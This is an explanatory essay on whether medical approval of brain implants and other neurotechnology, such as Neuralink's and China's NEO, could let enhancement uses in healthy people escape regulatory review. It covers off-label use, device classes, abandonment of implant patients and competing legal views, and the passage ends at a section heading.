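# Does medical approval let enhancement technologies escape oversight?

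## The devices, the basic terms and where approval stands

Neurotechnology refers to devices that record or change the activity of the nervous system. Hospitals have fitted some of them for decades, while others have only just left the laboratory. Regulators authorise the implanted kinds as treatments for a particular disease or disability. Some makers want to go beyond treatment. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, hopes to put its device in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025). How a medical authorisation would affect such a plan depends on what the devices do and exactly what a regulator authorises.

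### Kinds of device

*Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026), by a law professor and a neurologist, defines its subject as devices that are inserted into the brain, the spinal cord or another part of the nervous system and excite, inhibit, record or otherwise interact with neurons. The most common is the cochlear implant. A processor worn behind the ear turns sound into electrical pulses, and electrodes in the inner ear pass the pulses to the hearing nerve, bypassing the damaged cells that would normally do this. In 1969 William House placed the first one that a patient's immune system did not reject, and surgeons have since placed more than a million.

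In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin. The pulses dampen the abnormal activity that causes tremor and stiffness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first cleared the method in 1997 for Parkinson's disease and essential tremor. Deep brain stimulation and the cochlear implant are both forms of neurostimulation, which means changing nerve or brain activity with electricity, magnetism or ultrasound, from inside or outside the body. A newer device, the RNS System from the US company NeuroPace, sends pulses only when it detects the abnormal activity of an epileptic seizure.

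A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer or machine; some BCIs also send signals back. The best-known BCI is Neuralink's N1. A surgeon sets the implant into the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain. When the user tries to move a hand, neurons in the areas that control movement fire in a certain pattern. The electrodes record the pattern, and software called a decoder converts it into the motion of a cursor. Decoders are usually trained AI models, and they can turn brain activity into text, movement or commands. Brain signals vary and evolve, so the pattern that matches a given command changes and, as Saver and Saver note, a BCI needs constant recalibration.

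Other recording implants are placed outside the brain tissue. The Stentrode, made by Synchron, sits inside a blood vessel, and some arrays lie on the brain's surface or just outside the membrane around it. Electrodes closer to the neurons record finer signals but require more invasive surgery.

The distinction between BCIs and stimulators is not quite settled, because the RNS System, a stimulator, also records brain activity. Paradromics, a US company with its own BCI in trials, distinguishes them by purpose in *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S.* A BCI decodes a person's intentions to control something outside the body, while a recording stimulator uses its recordings to time its own treatment. The Chinese regulator adopted a broader definition of BCIs in June 2026, which includes devices whose decoded signals adjust or trigger stimulation, according to *Clinical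 Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* (Chen, Qing and colleagues, 2026).

Some wearable devices record brain activity through the scalp by electroencephalography (EEG), though the skull blurs the signal. In stroke rehabilitation, an EEG headset detects that the patient is trying to move a hand and triggers a motorised glove or brace that moves it. IpsiHand, made by the US company Neurolutions, works this way. In 2024 the US agency that runs Medicare gave it a billing code, which Neurolutions (2024) describes as the first for a BCI-controlled therapy. The medical evidence is still thin. Chen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight randomised trials with 235 stroke patients in which arm function improved more with BCI training than without it, but they rate the certainty of that evidence as low to moderate. Other wearables stimulate the brain. In transcranial direct current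 stimulation, for instance, a weak current passes between electrodes on the scalp.

Worn devices such as headsets can spread to healthy people much more easily than implants, which require a surgeon and a hospital. A buyer can put on a headset at home.

### Therapy and enhancement

Therapy is the use of a product to treat, relieve or compensate for a disease, injury or disability. Enhancement is the use of a product to raise a healthy person's abilities above their usual level. Because both definitions depend on how a product is used and who uses it, the same implant could serve either purpose.

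No implant that strengthens memory in people with early dementia is on sale, though Musk has invited the public to imagine a parent with dementia who recognises their child again. For a patient who already loses familiar names, such an implant would clearly be therapy. But memory also weakens in ordinary ageing, and no sharp boundary separates that from early dementia, so whoever sets the threshold for diagnosis also decides how many users are patients. The implant could also raise memory above the patient's old level. If a woman of seventy ended up with a better memory than she had at forty, she would still be a patient by the definitions above, but she would have the result a healthy buyer would pay for. It is hard to say at which stimulator setting her doctor should have stopped.

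Cursor control by thought is awkward for a different reason. The therapy compensates for paralysis by giving the user a direct route from brain to computer, which nobody has by nature. Surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London gave seven paralysed people Neuralink's implant between October and December 2025. One of them, Sebastian Gomez, a medical student who lost the use of his limbs in a diving accident, now operates a computer and a mobile phone through the implant (UCLH, 2026). It does not cure paralysis or restore movement, sensation or natural speech (Silverman, 2026).

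Saver and Saver describe cognitive enhancement as a boost to brain power "beyond normal levels". Memory and processing speed have normal levels to compare against, but a direct route from brain to computer does not. One could instead compare results, such as the user's cursor speed with that of an able-bodied person using a mouse. A paralysed user would then count as below normal today and above normal once decoders improve, even though the disability had not changed.

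Regulators do not try to settle any of this by examining the hardware. They go largely by the purpose that the maker states.

### How a device reaches the US market

Since the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, the FDA has sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, such as bandages and tongue depressors, most of which need no review before sale. Class II includes powered wheelchairs and pregnancy tests, and the FDA may add controls for each type of device, such as performance standards. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, such as implanted pacemakers. These generally need premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route, for which the maker normally submits clinical trials. A lighter route, 510(k) clearance, is open to devices substantially equivalent to one already legally sold and often requires no new trial.

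Not all neural implants are in Class III, which has the strictest approval route. Saver and Saver cite a review that looked at neural implants in an international database of recalls and safety alerts and found 57 per cent in Class II and 40 per cent in Class III. The database covers devices that had a recall or safety alert, so the shares among all implants on sale may differ.

The FDA may let a device of any class onto the general market only if it finds, with any necessary controls in place, a "reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness of the device". This standard requires neither certainty nor an absence of risk. Brain surgery always carries some risk of infection and other complications, but reviewers can accept that risk for someone who cannot move or speak because the benefit is large. The same surgery on someone with no condition to relieve would need a quite different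 justification. The finding therefore applies to a particular purpose in a particular group of people, and two terms define that purpose and group.

Intended use is the purpose a maker states for a product, and it largely decides how the product is regulated. A headset sold to treat stroke is a medical device, while much the same headset sold for games may not be. China Daily's *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain computer interface devices* (2026) reports that China now requires makers of brain-computer interface products outside its device rules to state that the products are "not for medical purposes". An indication is narrower. It is the condition and patient group for which a regulator has authorised the product.

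The RNS System has a narrow indication. NeuroPace's *Inpatient Hospital Coding Guide* (2026) gives the FDA's wording, which covers people aged 18 or older with partial-onset seizures, meaning seizures that begin in one area of the brain. Tests must have traced the seizures to no more than two sites, at least two epilepsy drugs must have failed, and the seizures must still be frequent. The implant is approved only as an addition to other treatment. According to Saver and Saver, NeuroPace spent sixteen years and more than $315 million to get this approval.

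Off-label use is the use of an authorised product for a purpose or patient group outside its indication. A neurologist would be using the RNS System off label by giving it to a sixteen-year-old with the kind of seizures it is approved to treat, or to a healthy adult to sharpen concentration. US law generally leaves both choices to doctors, although the trials behind the approval are highly informative about the first use and provide almost no evidence of benefit for the second. A manufacturer can also ask the regulator to approve a further indication. Deep brain stimulation was extended in this way to dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions, in 2003 and to epilepsy in 2018.

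Makers need human data before they can apply to sell a device. The Investigational Device Exemption allows a device into clinical trials to collect data on its safety and effectiveness (Shapiro, *Trial of brain-computer interface device for ALS now enrolling*). In 2022 the FDA turned down Neuralink's first request to test its implant in people, but it agreed the following year (Scientific American, *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*). Early trials under the exemption are small and mostly concern safety. A later, pivotal trial is meant to supply the main evidence for an application to sell the device.

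### Where approval stands at the end of 2026

BCIs for movement remain rare. According to Saver and Saver, fewer than 200 people had received a permanent one as of 2026. Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory in Shanghai, gives a more recent count for China in 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), a Chinese trade report from mid-November. He says about 120 people there have had a BCI in place for more than a month. Neuralink has more than 30 participants, and Synchron reported ten in November 2025. These figures add up to more than 160, but they come from different dates and leave out smaller research groups. The total is probably still under 200 but may soon pass that.

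China is the only country that has approved such an implant for general sale. On 13 March 2026 its regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, approved NEO as a Class III device (China also has three classes). The Shanghai company Neuracle developed NEO with Tsinghua University. The coin-sized implant has eight electrodes and rests on the brain's outer membrane without entering the brain. It records the signals that accompany an attempt to grasp, and an air-driven glove then closes the hand. NEO is approved to compensate for lost hand movement in people with a spinal cord injury between the second and sixth neck vertebrae (C2 to C6). According to Paradromics, patients must also be between 18 and 60 and still have some use of the upper arm.

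The approval was based on evidence from 36 people, four in a feasibility study and 32 in a trial at eleven hospitals. According to Paradromics, the trials followed patients for 18 months, all of them managed brain-controlled grasping at home, and the investigators reported no serious harm from the device. That is little evidence by the standards of drug approval, but it is not surprising for a first implant of its type.

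NEO was approved on 13 March and received its billing code on 15 March, according to GMT8 Press' *The world's first brain-computer interface innovative product has obtained medical insurance coding* (2026). Dhawan (2026), in *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*, attributes the speed to the national insurance agency having set up price categories for BCI procedures about a year earlier, before any product existed to fill them. The agency only had to add NEO to the existing categories.

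Insurance can pay for a product only if it has a code, but a code does not guarantee payment. In a notice of 24 March, Shanghai's insurance authority added BCI implant materials to the city's catalogue but marked them "not paid" (上海市医疗保障局, *关于新增本市部分医保医用耗材目录的通知*, 2026). Paradromics, which has an interest in playing down a Chinese competitor, estimates that the whole procedure costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $41,000 to $69,000). Uptake has been slow. Fudan University's *World's First* (2026) reports that surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai carried out the first implantation on prescription on 13 July, in a patient with a spinal cord injury from a car accident ten years earlier. By mid-November doctors had written twelve prescriptions, and a supplementary insurance scheme in Shanghai had begun to cover the product.

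Healthy people are unlikely to want NEO itself, because they can already close their hands. If anything spreads from it, it will be the wireless recording, the decoder and the surgeons' experience.

No implanted BCI is on general sale in the United States. Precision Neuroscience obtained 510(k) clearance for a thin electrode array in April 2025, but no US maker has premarket approval for long-term implantation. Neuralink's project is the most advanced. On 25 November 2026 the company announced that the FDA had permitted LINK, which Neuralink calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the country. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells for voluntary movement, may be eligible. Neuralink did not announce how many people will take part or how long the trial will run. The implant remains investigational, and Silverman stresses that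 even a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market.

The devices probably won't go on sale soon. Review of a new Class III implant can take 12 to 18 months after the application, according to *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). The commission wants the process to go faster. Even if LINK's review took only a year, US approval would come at the very end of 2028 or in 2029. The business analysts cited by Saver and Saver expect the first launches in 2030 at the earliest.

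### The question

If the FDA one day approves an implant like Neuralink's for people with ALS, would that also open a path to healthy users that no authority has examined? This is called drift, the spread of an authorised product, or of the technology in it, to people or purposes that the authorisation did not assess.

Some writers believe that medical approval would let enhancement technologies escape oversight, because once a product is lawfully on sale for patients, little in the law stops healthy people from buying it. Others, including Saver and Saver, reply that existing medical review already deals with the main risks, and that special requirements for brain devices would deter useful treatments. Still others think that medical regulators may be the wrong people to judge benefits to healthy people, since their work is to weigh risks against the relief of disease. They see the real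 dispute as being over who should judge those benefits.

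## The view that medical approval lets enhancement in without review

In *Ambiguities in Neurotech Regulation* (Issues in Science and Technology, Winter 2023), Lucille Nalbach Tournas and Walter G. Johnson warn that a brain-computer interface could win FDA approval for a narrow purpose, such as helping people with a severe physical impairment. Doctors could then use it to modify behaviour or enhance cognition "without any formal assessment of risks and benefits". They were responding to a 2021 court ruling that the FDA could not ban one use of an electric shock device while leaving the device on sale for other uses.

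Tournas and Johnson accept off-label use in general. It lets doctors help patients whose conditions are too complex for clinical trials, and it caused little controversy before the ruling. But they worry that after approval, judgements about safety, risk and clinical value pass to individual practitioners and the organisations they work for, and they worry more the more powerful the device is.

Cognitive enhancement takes up only a few words of their article. Most of their examples are of people whose behaviour others want to change, including children with autism and, in the past, gay men who received painful electric shocks in psychological studies. A healthy adult who asks a surgeon for an implant is in a different position, because nobody is imposing it. To cover that case the argument needs more premises than the article contains. In full it runs as follows:

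1. Regulators assess a product for the use its maker states.
2. Once the product is on sale, doctors may use it for other purposes.
3. The maker has a reason to want the much larger market of healthy people.
4. Nobody has the job of assessing the new use before it begins.
5. An implant is hard to remove, so a mistake is hard to correct.

If all five claims hold, approving an implant for a small group of patients can lead to healthy people getting it before any authority has considered whether that is wise. Tournas and Johnson argue only for the legal claims, which are those about regulators, doctors and the lack of an assessor. The claim about the market is commercial, and how hard an implant is to remove is an empirical question for surgeons.

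The stated use matters because evidence from patients may not carry over to healthy people. Neuralink's threads go into the part of the brain that controls movement. If they slightly weakened a hand, a pianist would notice, but nobody would notice in a patient whose hand was already paralysed by a complete spinal cord injury. A trial in paralysed people could therefore meet the FDA's standard and still miss one of the main risks to a healthy buyer. Device trials also do not address inequality or the wider effect on society, both of which Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, counts among the problems that implants for enhancement would raise.

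The claim that nobody assesses the new use is a little too strong, because a surgeon who agrees to operate has to judge the risk for that one person and may have to answer for that judgement to a licensing board or a court. Tournas and Johnson want to build on these checks by asking professional societies and state boards to set standards of care. But no one has to collect evidence about the use as a whole before the first operation.

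Their main request was for Congress to give the FDA clear authority to ban a single use of a BCI. Congress did most of this in December 2022, about when the article came out, by letting the agency ban a device for one intended use and leave it on sale for others. The FDA can now act against a harmful enhancement use without taking the implant away from patients. However, a ban usually follows evidence of harm and can be slow, as when the agency deliberated for six years before banning the shock device.

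The value of a late ban depends on whether people can have the implant removed. According to Neurotech Reports, surgeons placed Paradromics' Connexus implant in a patient's brain, recorded signals and removed it intact, all in less than 20 minutes. But the patient was already having brain surgery for epilepsy, and the implant had no time to settle in the tissue. Someone who had carried one for five years would need a second operation, and a twenty-minute test doesn't show what removal would then do to the surrounding brain. Makers want these devices to stay in. In the Milken Institute's *Mind Over Matter* (2026), the transcript of a conference panel, Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, describes a sensor that can remain in the brain "for a lifetime".

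### What the companies want

Neuralink is open about its interest in healthy people. Its stated mission, on its website, is to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and "unlock human potential tomorrow". DJ Seo, its president and co-founder, said at a conference in Seoul in 2025 that within about three to four years there would be "someone who's otherwise healthy who's going to get a Neuralink", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Bloomberg reports that the company's eventual goal is consumer technology.

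Musk's reason is that people communicate too slowly with artificial intelligence, as he explained in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He said that an AI may communicate at terabits per second while a person manages a few bits, which for the AI would be "like talking to a tree". Neuralink's long-term aspiration is to improve "the AI human symbiosis" by making the connection faster. That reason applies equally to everyone who uses AI, whether or not they have paralysis.

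He still put patients first, arguing that no one can eliminate the risk of a new device, so the earliest users should be those with the most to gain. He said the company could consider augmentation once thousands of people had used the implant for years and the risk was minimal.

Reuters' *Neuralink targets $1 billion revenue by 2031, Bloomberg News reports* (2025) cites investor documents in which the company plans 20,000 implants a year and at least $1 billion in annual revenue by 2031. A longer Reuters version adds that Neuralink expects regulatory approval by 2029 for Telepathy, its communication implant, followed by 2,000 operations a year bringing in $100 million. Both projections imply revenue of about $50,000 an operation.

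Seo's remark is much better evidence that Neuralink means to sell to healthy people than the company's target of 20,000 a year. The target is weak evidence because Neuralink could reach it with patients alone. Only about 5,000 Americans are diagnosed with ALS each year, according to Engadget's *Synchron's BCI implants may help paralyzed patients reconnect with the world*, but Neuralink's plan also includes Blindsight for blindness and Deep for tremor and Parkinson's disease. Synchron hopes to help 15 million people with motor impairments.

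Merge Labs, a newer company, is at least as open about it. Its co-founders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and it has raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, Merge will begin with medical trials, but its long-term plan depends on reaching the general public. Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor and co-founder, says the team is designing something its members would want to use themselves. Sumner Norman, another co-founder, believes that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", because technology that restores a lost function can later create a new one. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents BCIs as a way for "anyone" to interact with AI.

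Merge has no product yet. It hopes to detect the activity of neurons with ultrasound, helped by proteins that strengthen the signal. A gene therapy would presumably have to deliver the proteins, and no gene therapy can yet spread widely enough through the brain. Any such therapy would also need a regulator's approval, so although Merge clearly wants healthy users, it is unlikely to reach them without review.

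Synchron has presented itself as the exception. "We're not building a BCI to control Spotify or to watch Netflix," Oxley told Engadget, describing the aim as restoring the agency that able-bodied people take for granted. But the company's stated vision, to "restore, extend and protect human agency", is broader. A feature reposted by the blog amediadragon (2025) describes Oxley as committed to patients with paralysis but realistic about wider demand for enhancement in the coming years.

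At the Milken Institute panel, the moderator asked Oxley where he would draw the line between restoring lost function and enhancing people, and he did not draw one. He expected the next ten years to be mainly about patients' self-determination, and he saw a growing conflict between autonomy and privacy, which he left to regulators, especially the FDA, to manage. Paradromics' position is less clear. Its *Clinical Study* describes Connexus as "initially" for people with severe motor impairments, which may mean only that other patients will come later.

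### From wanting healthy users to avoiding review

Makers do want the larger market, or at least keep that option open. That doesn't mean they will reach it without review, and some of the same statements are evidence against it. A product can be used off-label only if it is already on sale for another use. Until a long-term BCI reaches the US market, a healthy person there could lawfully receive one only in an FDA-permitted trial.

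Seo spoke of "someone", and one healthy recipient by 2030 sounds more like a trial volunteer than a customer. The dates fit this too, because if Neuralink gets approval in 2029, as the investor documents assume, doctors would have at most a year to start off-label implants before Seo's date. If approval slips into the 2030s, a healthy person would have to join a trial or go abroad to get an implant by 2030.

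Neuralink's timelines are likely to slip, as they have before. Toh (2017), in *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers*, reported that Musk was aiming for a product for severe brain injuries in about four years. More than nine years later, Neuralink has nothing on sale. In the 2024 interview, Musk hoped for ten recipients by the end of that year, and the company reported twelve in September 2025.

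A maker can also apply for approval of the new use. Deep brain stimulation gained its later indications this way, and a company that wanted healthy customers could run a trial in healthy people and apply too. The regulator might well refuse, which would also be oversight. Fortune (2022) thought it unclear whether regulators would allow implants in able-bodied people, since the risks of the device and the surgery might be hard to justify. But someone who holds the view can answer that the off-label route is attractive because it avoids both a likely refusal and the kind of time and money that NeuroPace spent on its approval.

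The off-label route has its own commercial drawbacks. US law restricts how makers promote unauthorised uses, and insurers have little reason to pay for them. The customer would need about $50,000 and a surgeon willing to open a healthy skull. Demand is also doubtful because, as a neurologist quoted by Confino (2024) in *The dream of mentally responding to text messages and emails* put it, "People like their skulls". IBTimes UK reports that at the end of 2025 Musk announced "a streamlined, almost entirely automated surgical procedure" for the following year. If that makes the operation easier, fewer people will be put off.

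Neuralink's plan to run five large clinics itself is more worrying. The case for leaving off-label use to doctors depends on their independence, and a surgeon whose employer makes the implant is less independent than one at a university hospital. The three products in the investor documents are all for patients. But if the clinics began to accept healthy people, the manufacturer would employ the individual practitioners to whom Tournas and Johnson are reluctant to leave the decision.

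Discussing the plan publicly makes it harder to carry out without review. A company that sold an implant to patients while recommending it to everyone else would give it a second intended use that the FDA never assessed. It is less clear whether podcast remarks about the distant future would also create a new intended use.

One part of Musk's plan needs no off-label use. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that Neuralink would probably aim for augmentation first in people with damaged neurons, and give a quadriplegic a faster data rate than healthy people have. "While we're in there, why not?" he said. Blindsight would start with low resolution but might eventually surpass natural sight and detect infrared and ultraviolet. In May 2026, he spoke of "perhaps superhuman vision" for blind patients.

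These recipients would be patients with the condition for which the FDA had reviewed and approved the implant. Its reviewers would be looking for relief of a disability, and they would probably see performance above the normal range as a better result rather than a separate question. By the time a healthy person asked for the same implant, a version that exceeded ordinary abilities could have been on sale for years. Patients would also have built up the safety record that Musk treats as the condition for going further, though he did not say who would decide that the risk had become minimal.

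## The view that medical review is strict enough and special rules would do harm

Saver and Saver distrust special rules for brain devices, which would include any rule against putting brain implants into healthy people. They think the current US mix of FDA review, research regulation and informed consent "generally addresses the more salient risks" and strikes a reasonable balance between protecting patients and letting useful devices through. In their view, stricter requirements for neural implants alone would mostly hold back treatment for people who badly need it.

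They do find gaps in the system, some of them troubling. They are not replying to Tournas and Johnson, and their article does not discuss off-label use. The part of the case about off-label use comes from doctors who use brain and nerve stimulators this way in children.

### Are brain devices a special case?

Neuroexceptionalism is the idea that brain technology needs stricter rules and ethical guidance than other medical technology. Its supporters reason that personality, memory and free will depend on the brain, so a faulty or misused brain device could change who a person is. Dara Hallinan and three colleagues still called the debate "emergent" in 2021, according to HealthLawProf Blog's *Neuroexceptionalism* (2022), but lawmakers had faced a similar question with HIV and genetic tests. They wrote separate confidentiality and reporting rules for both because the results could expose people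 to stigma and discrimination. Support for these special rules has since declined, and Saver and Saver think the same may happen with brain devices.

Supporters of this view argue mostly by comparing implants with existing treatments. An implant may change a patient's personality, but so may some antidepressants and the steroids that doctors prescribe for asthma. It may stay in the body for life, as pacemakers and breast implants can. Brain recordings are sensitive, but a prescription can also reveal a lot about someone's state of mind. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, says it has given him privacy, because he used to depend on other people for things as simple as playing a game.

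The problems with informed consent for neural implants also occur elsewhere in medicine. In one study of people with neural implants, about a third could not remember, a few days or weeks later, any discussion of what would happen to the device after the trial. Researchers have also found poor recall among patients who had hip replacements or took part in antibiotic trials, so it would be odd to improve the consent process only for implant patients.

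This argument works less well for the loss of a treatment. Saver and Saver argue that people become just as attached to other therapies, and their fullest example is a Parkinson's drug that Amgen stopped testing after disappointing results. Some participants were sure the drug had helped them and sued, without success, to keep getting it. But they had received it through tubes surgically placed in their brains, which is so similar to having a neural implant that the example provides little evidence about medicine in general.

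Saver and Saver conclude that the differences are arguably a matter of degree. But device law already accounts for degree, since the FDA's three classes impose stricter rules as the risk rises. Saver and Saver could answer that a brain implant and a pacemaker both belong in the top class because both are dangerous, whichever organ they serve. That answer is good for Class III implants but weaker for the many neural implants in Class II, which may reach the market without a new trial.

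Saver and Saver fear that special rules would cause "overdeterrence". Suppose a company has money for one project and must choose between a heart device and a brain device. If only the brain device requires extra trials and years of support for former participants, the company has a reason to choose the heart device. Patients with epilepsy or paralysis then go without the brain device. The mechanism is plausible, and NeuroPace's sixteen years of work show that the ordinary route is already hard on a small company. But Saver and Saver don't estimate how many projects special rules would stop, or how large the extra cost would have to be to stop them.

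Public opinion is against them. In a Pew Research Center survey they cite, 83 per cent of respondents wanted brain chips tested to a higher standard than other medical devices. They worry that regulators who stress rare or unlikely dangers will add to public fears. They also quote Helen Mayberg, who treats severe depression with implants, on the people whose brains doctors cannot repair in any other way.

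### What off-label use does for patients

*Bridging the Gap in FDA Approval for Pediatric Neuromodulation Devices* (Shaikhouni, Brandon and Criss, 2025) describes how much children's medicine relies on off-label use. For children whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs, the FDA has approved only one kind of stimulator, a device with a lead around the vagus nerve in the neck, and only from the age of four. Deep brain stimulation and the RNS System are approved for epilepsy in adults, but doctors now commonly use both in children.

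Trials in children are hard to run. Few children have any one of these conditions, parents hesitate to consent when nobody knows the risks, and the market is too small for makers to recover their costs. As a result, researchers never study most devices in the children who use them, according to *Opportunities for Regulatory Changes to Promote Pediatric Device Innovation*. Off-label use is also common outside children's medicine. *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* gives an estimate that 60 to 75 per cent of drugs and devices combined are used off-label.

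Off-label use can also lead to proper evidence. Its growth in treating epilepsy has prompted three trials of the RNS System in patients aged twelve or older, which may result in wider approval. Shaikhouni and colleagues accept that the growing off-label use leaves both risk and benefit to the child unclear. Much of the evidence on stimulation for children's pain consists of single cases, and one of the better studies, on bladder control, had 26 children.

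This is a strong defence of leaving doctors free to treat the sick, but it doesn't easily apply to healthy adults. A child with seizures has a disease close to the one in the adult trials, and testing the treatment in children is so difficult that doctors go without a trial. Healthy adults can consent for themselves and there is no shortage of them, although an ethics board might well refuse a study that opened their skulls for no medical benefit. In principle, a ban on implants for healthy people would not affect these children, but someone would have to write a definition of "healthy" that excluded patients with early memory loss.

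### Surgery as a deterrent

Implanting a device in the brain can cause stroke, infection, bleeding inside the skull or a clot in the lungs. Saver and Saver add that once tissue has grown around the device, removing it may be more dangerous than implanting it. These risks give healthy people good reason to avoid brain implants, with or without regulatory oversight.

The benefit is also far off. Saver and Saver think cognitive enhancement is likely the most distant of the proposed uses for neural implants. They quote Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, who said that Musk's dreams of it are "so far from reality" that, at least for now, no one else needs to fear them.

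Greely made his remark in 2022, before Neuralink had operated on anyone. It has held up reasonably well for memory and reasoning, because the implants now in trials mainly decode attempts to move or speak. But Musk wants healthy people to have implants for a faster connection to computers, and a decoder that outpaced a mouse and keyboard would provide that without improving their thinking.

One hospital's records allow a rough test of how often fear of surgery deters patients. *The Decline of Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* (Pinckard-Dover, Ward and Foote, 2021) reviews the files of 25 people whom the University of Florida identified as candidates between 2002 and 2020. Only one turned the operation down because of its risks. Seven others had the hospital's approval but could not go ahead because their private insurers refused to pay. One wealthy patient paid $104,000.

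These patients were desperate because their disorder was severe and other treatments had failed, so their courage is little evidence of what someone who merely wants to type faster would do. Still, among people who wanted the operation, far more went without it because of money than because of fear. People also accept surgery they don't medically need, such as breast augmentation, though its risks are much smaller.

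The same records bear on overdeterrence. In 2009 the FDA authorised the treatment through a humanitarian device exemption, which sets lighter requirements for devices that serve small groups of patients. Pinckard-Dover and colleagues expected more operations to follow. The hospital had treated six of seven candidates before the exemption, when a research grant covered the cost, but it treated nine of eighteen afterwards. The sample is small and comes from one centre, but it suggests that insurers can keep a device from patients even when the regulator has eased its requirements.

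Supporters of medical review can also point to products that never go through it. Companies sell headbands that record brain activity directly to consumers, with no doctor involved. According to The Regulatory Review's *Navigating Neurotechnological Regulations*, the researchers Navarro and Dura-Bernal warn that a growing number of such companies want to sell products that the authorities do not yet properly regulate. A firm that wanted to avoid scrutiny would do better to make a headband than to spend years in clinical trials. This is a fair point about wearables, but it does little to settle the argument about implants, which reach people only through medicine.

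### Abandonment

Saver and Saver are most concerned about a harm that patients have already suffered, which they call abandonment. A patient is abandoned when, through no fault of their own, they can no longer keep an implant working safely because the maker or the clinic has stopped supporting it. Support may end because the device failed in its trial, the maker ran out of money, or the maker found a more profitable product.

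In February 2013, the FDA approved Second Sight's Argus II, a device that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processor worn at the waist, which turned the pictures into simple patterns. Electrodes at the retina then stimulated the eye to produce flashes of light. According to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*, it was the first artificial vision device to receive FDA approval.

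About 350 people had Second Sight's implant, according to an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum cited in the BBC's *Bionic eyes*. It cost around $150,000 before surgery and training, and the company's website promised users future upgrades without another operation. Second Sight discontinued the implant in 2019, nearly went out of business in 2020 and turned to a brain implant called Orion. After that it offered users "virtual support" but no repairs or replacements.

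Barbara Campbell had used her Argus II for four years when it beeped and shut down as she was changing trains in the New York subway, according to Science Friday. Jeroen Perk's processor broke in November 2020. He considered having the implant removed, then found spare parts by asking other patients and doctors. Second Sight merged with a drug-delivery company in 2022 to form Vivani Medical. According to Vivani's annual report for 2025, Second Sight had to collect follow-up data on its trial patients until 2020, when the requirement ended with the FDA's approval. The required monitoring therefore stopped at about the same time as the support.

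FDA review could not have prevented this, because no statute or regulation clearly requires the agency to consider whether a manufacturer will still be in business in ten years. Courts offer little help either. In the Amgen cases, judges held that participants' consent forms were agreements with the researchers and did not bind the company.

Saver and Saver make four proposals. In the first and most original, the ethics board that approves a trial would require the company or research team to set aside money for support afterwards. Before the trial begins, they would have to post a bond, buy insurance or put funds in a separate account, so that the money would still be available if the company went bankrupt. The trial documents should also state the grounds on which the company may end support, and outside experts should review any decision to end it because of safety concerns or poor results.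 Second, they propose common technical standards, so that, for example, every implant could use the same batteries. Third, a public register would list each implant's recalls and reported harms, and doctors would also have to report harms. Fourth, makers would have to run a short feasibility study in a few people before a larger trial.

They want the funding rule to cover every technology that patients may lose in this way, which fits their objection to special treatment. The other three proposals are for neural implants, which makes them a mild form of neuroexceptionalism. It is hard to see why a register of brain implants is acceptable in principle when a stricter trial for them is not.

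The funding rule would also have left out many people like Second Sight's customers. Ethics boards oversee research, so the reserved money would protect trial participants but not patients who received the device as an approved treatment or healthy people who bought an implant off label. Common parts would have helped Perk more than the funding rule.

### Devices that both treat and enhance

Saver and Saver weaken their own case by writing that the FDA's test of safety and effectiveness "may be unduly narrow" for devices that could enhance patients as well as treat them, such as a memory implant for dementia. Reviewers are used to counting infections, bleeding and damage to brain tissue. They have no established way to value a faster reaction time, which some people would prize and others would not care about, or to weigh the distress of someone who has to give up the device and return to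 their earlier level of ability.

Effects on society, such as unequal access or stigma for people who refuse enhancement, fit the test even less well. Saver and Saver call the current criteria, as the agency has traditionally applied them, "underdeveloped and inadequate" for weighing such effects.

Even after this concession, they still think the FDA can judge whether an implant is safe enough for the patients who need it, and enhancement doesn't undermine that view. But they can no longer claim that existing review is enough for a device that also enhances. None of their four proposals deals with the problem, and they don't suggest who else might weigh the benefits. In effect, they answer that cognitive enhancement is too distant to be urgent. That is sensible while no healthy person has an implant, but it becomes harder to defend if Neuralink keeps to its date of 2030.

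Off-label use in a healthy person would escape even this narrow test, and the evidence behind the original approval might be weaker than usual. Under its Breakthrough Devices Program, the FDA accepts more uncertainty about devices for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions, and parts of Neuralink's system have breakthrough status. A healthy buyer would be relying on evidence that the FDA had accepted because paralysed patients had so few alternatives.

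## The dispute over who should judge an enhancement

Saver and Saver leave open who should judge the value of an enhancement. Binkley, Politz and Green had already proposed an answer in *Who, If Not the FDA, Should Regulate Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Devices?* (2021). They think the trouble starts with the question the FDA asks, which is whether a device is safe and effective. Whether a healthy person is better off with a faster link to a computer, and whether society is better off with many such people, are questions of value. Binkley and colleagues think the agency is neither used to such questions nor qualified to settle them.

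### A separate body for brain implants

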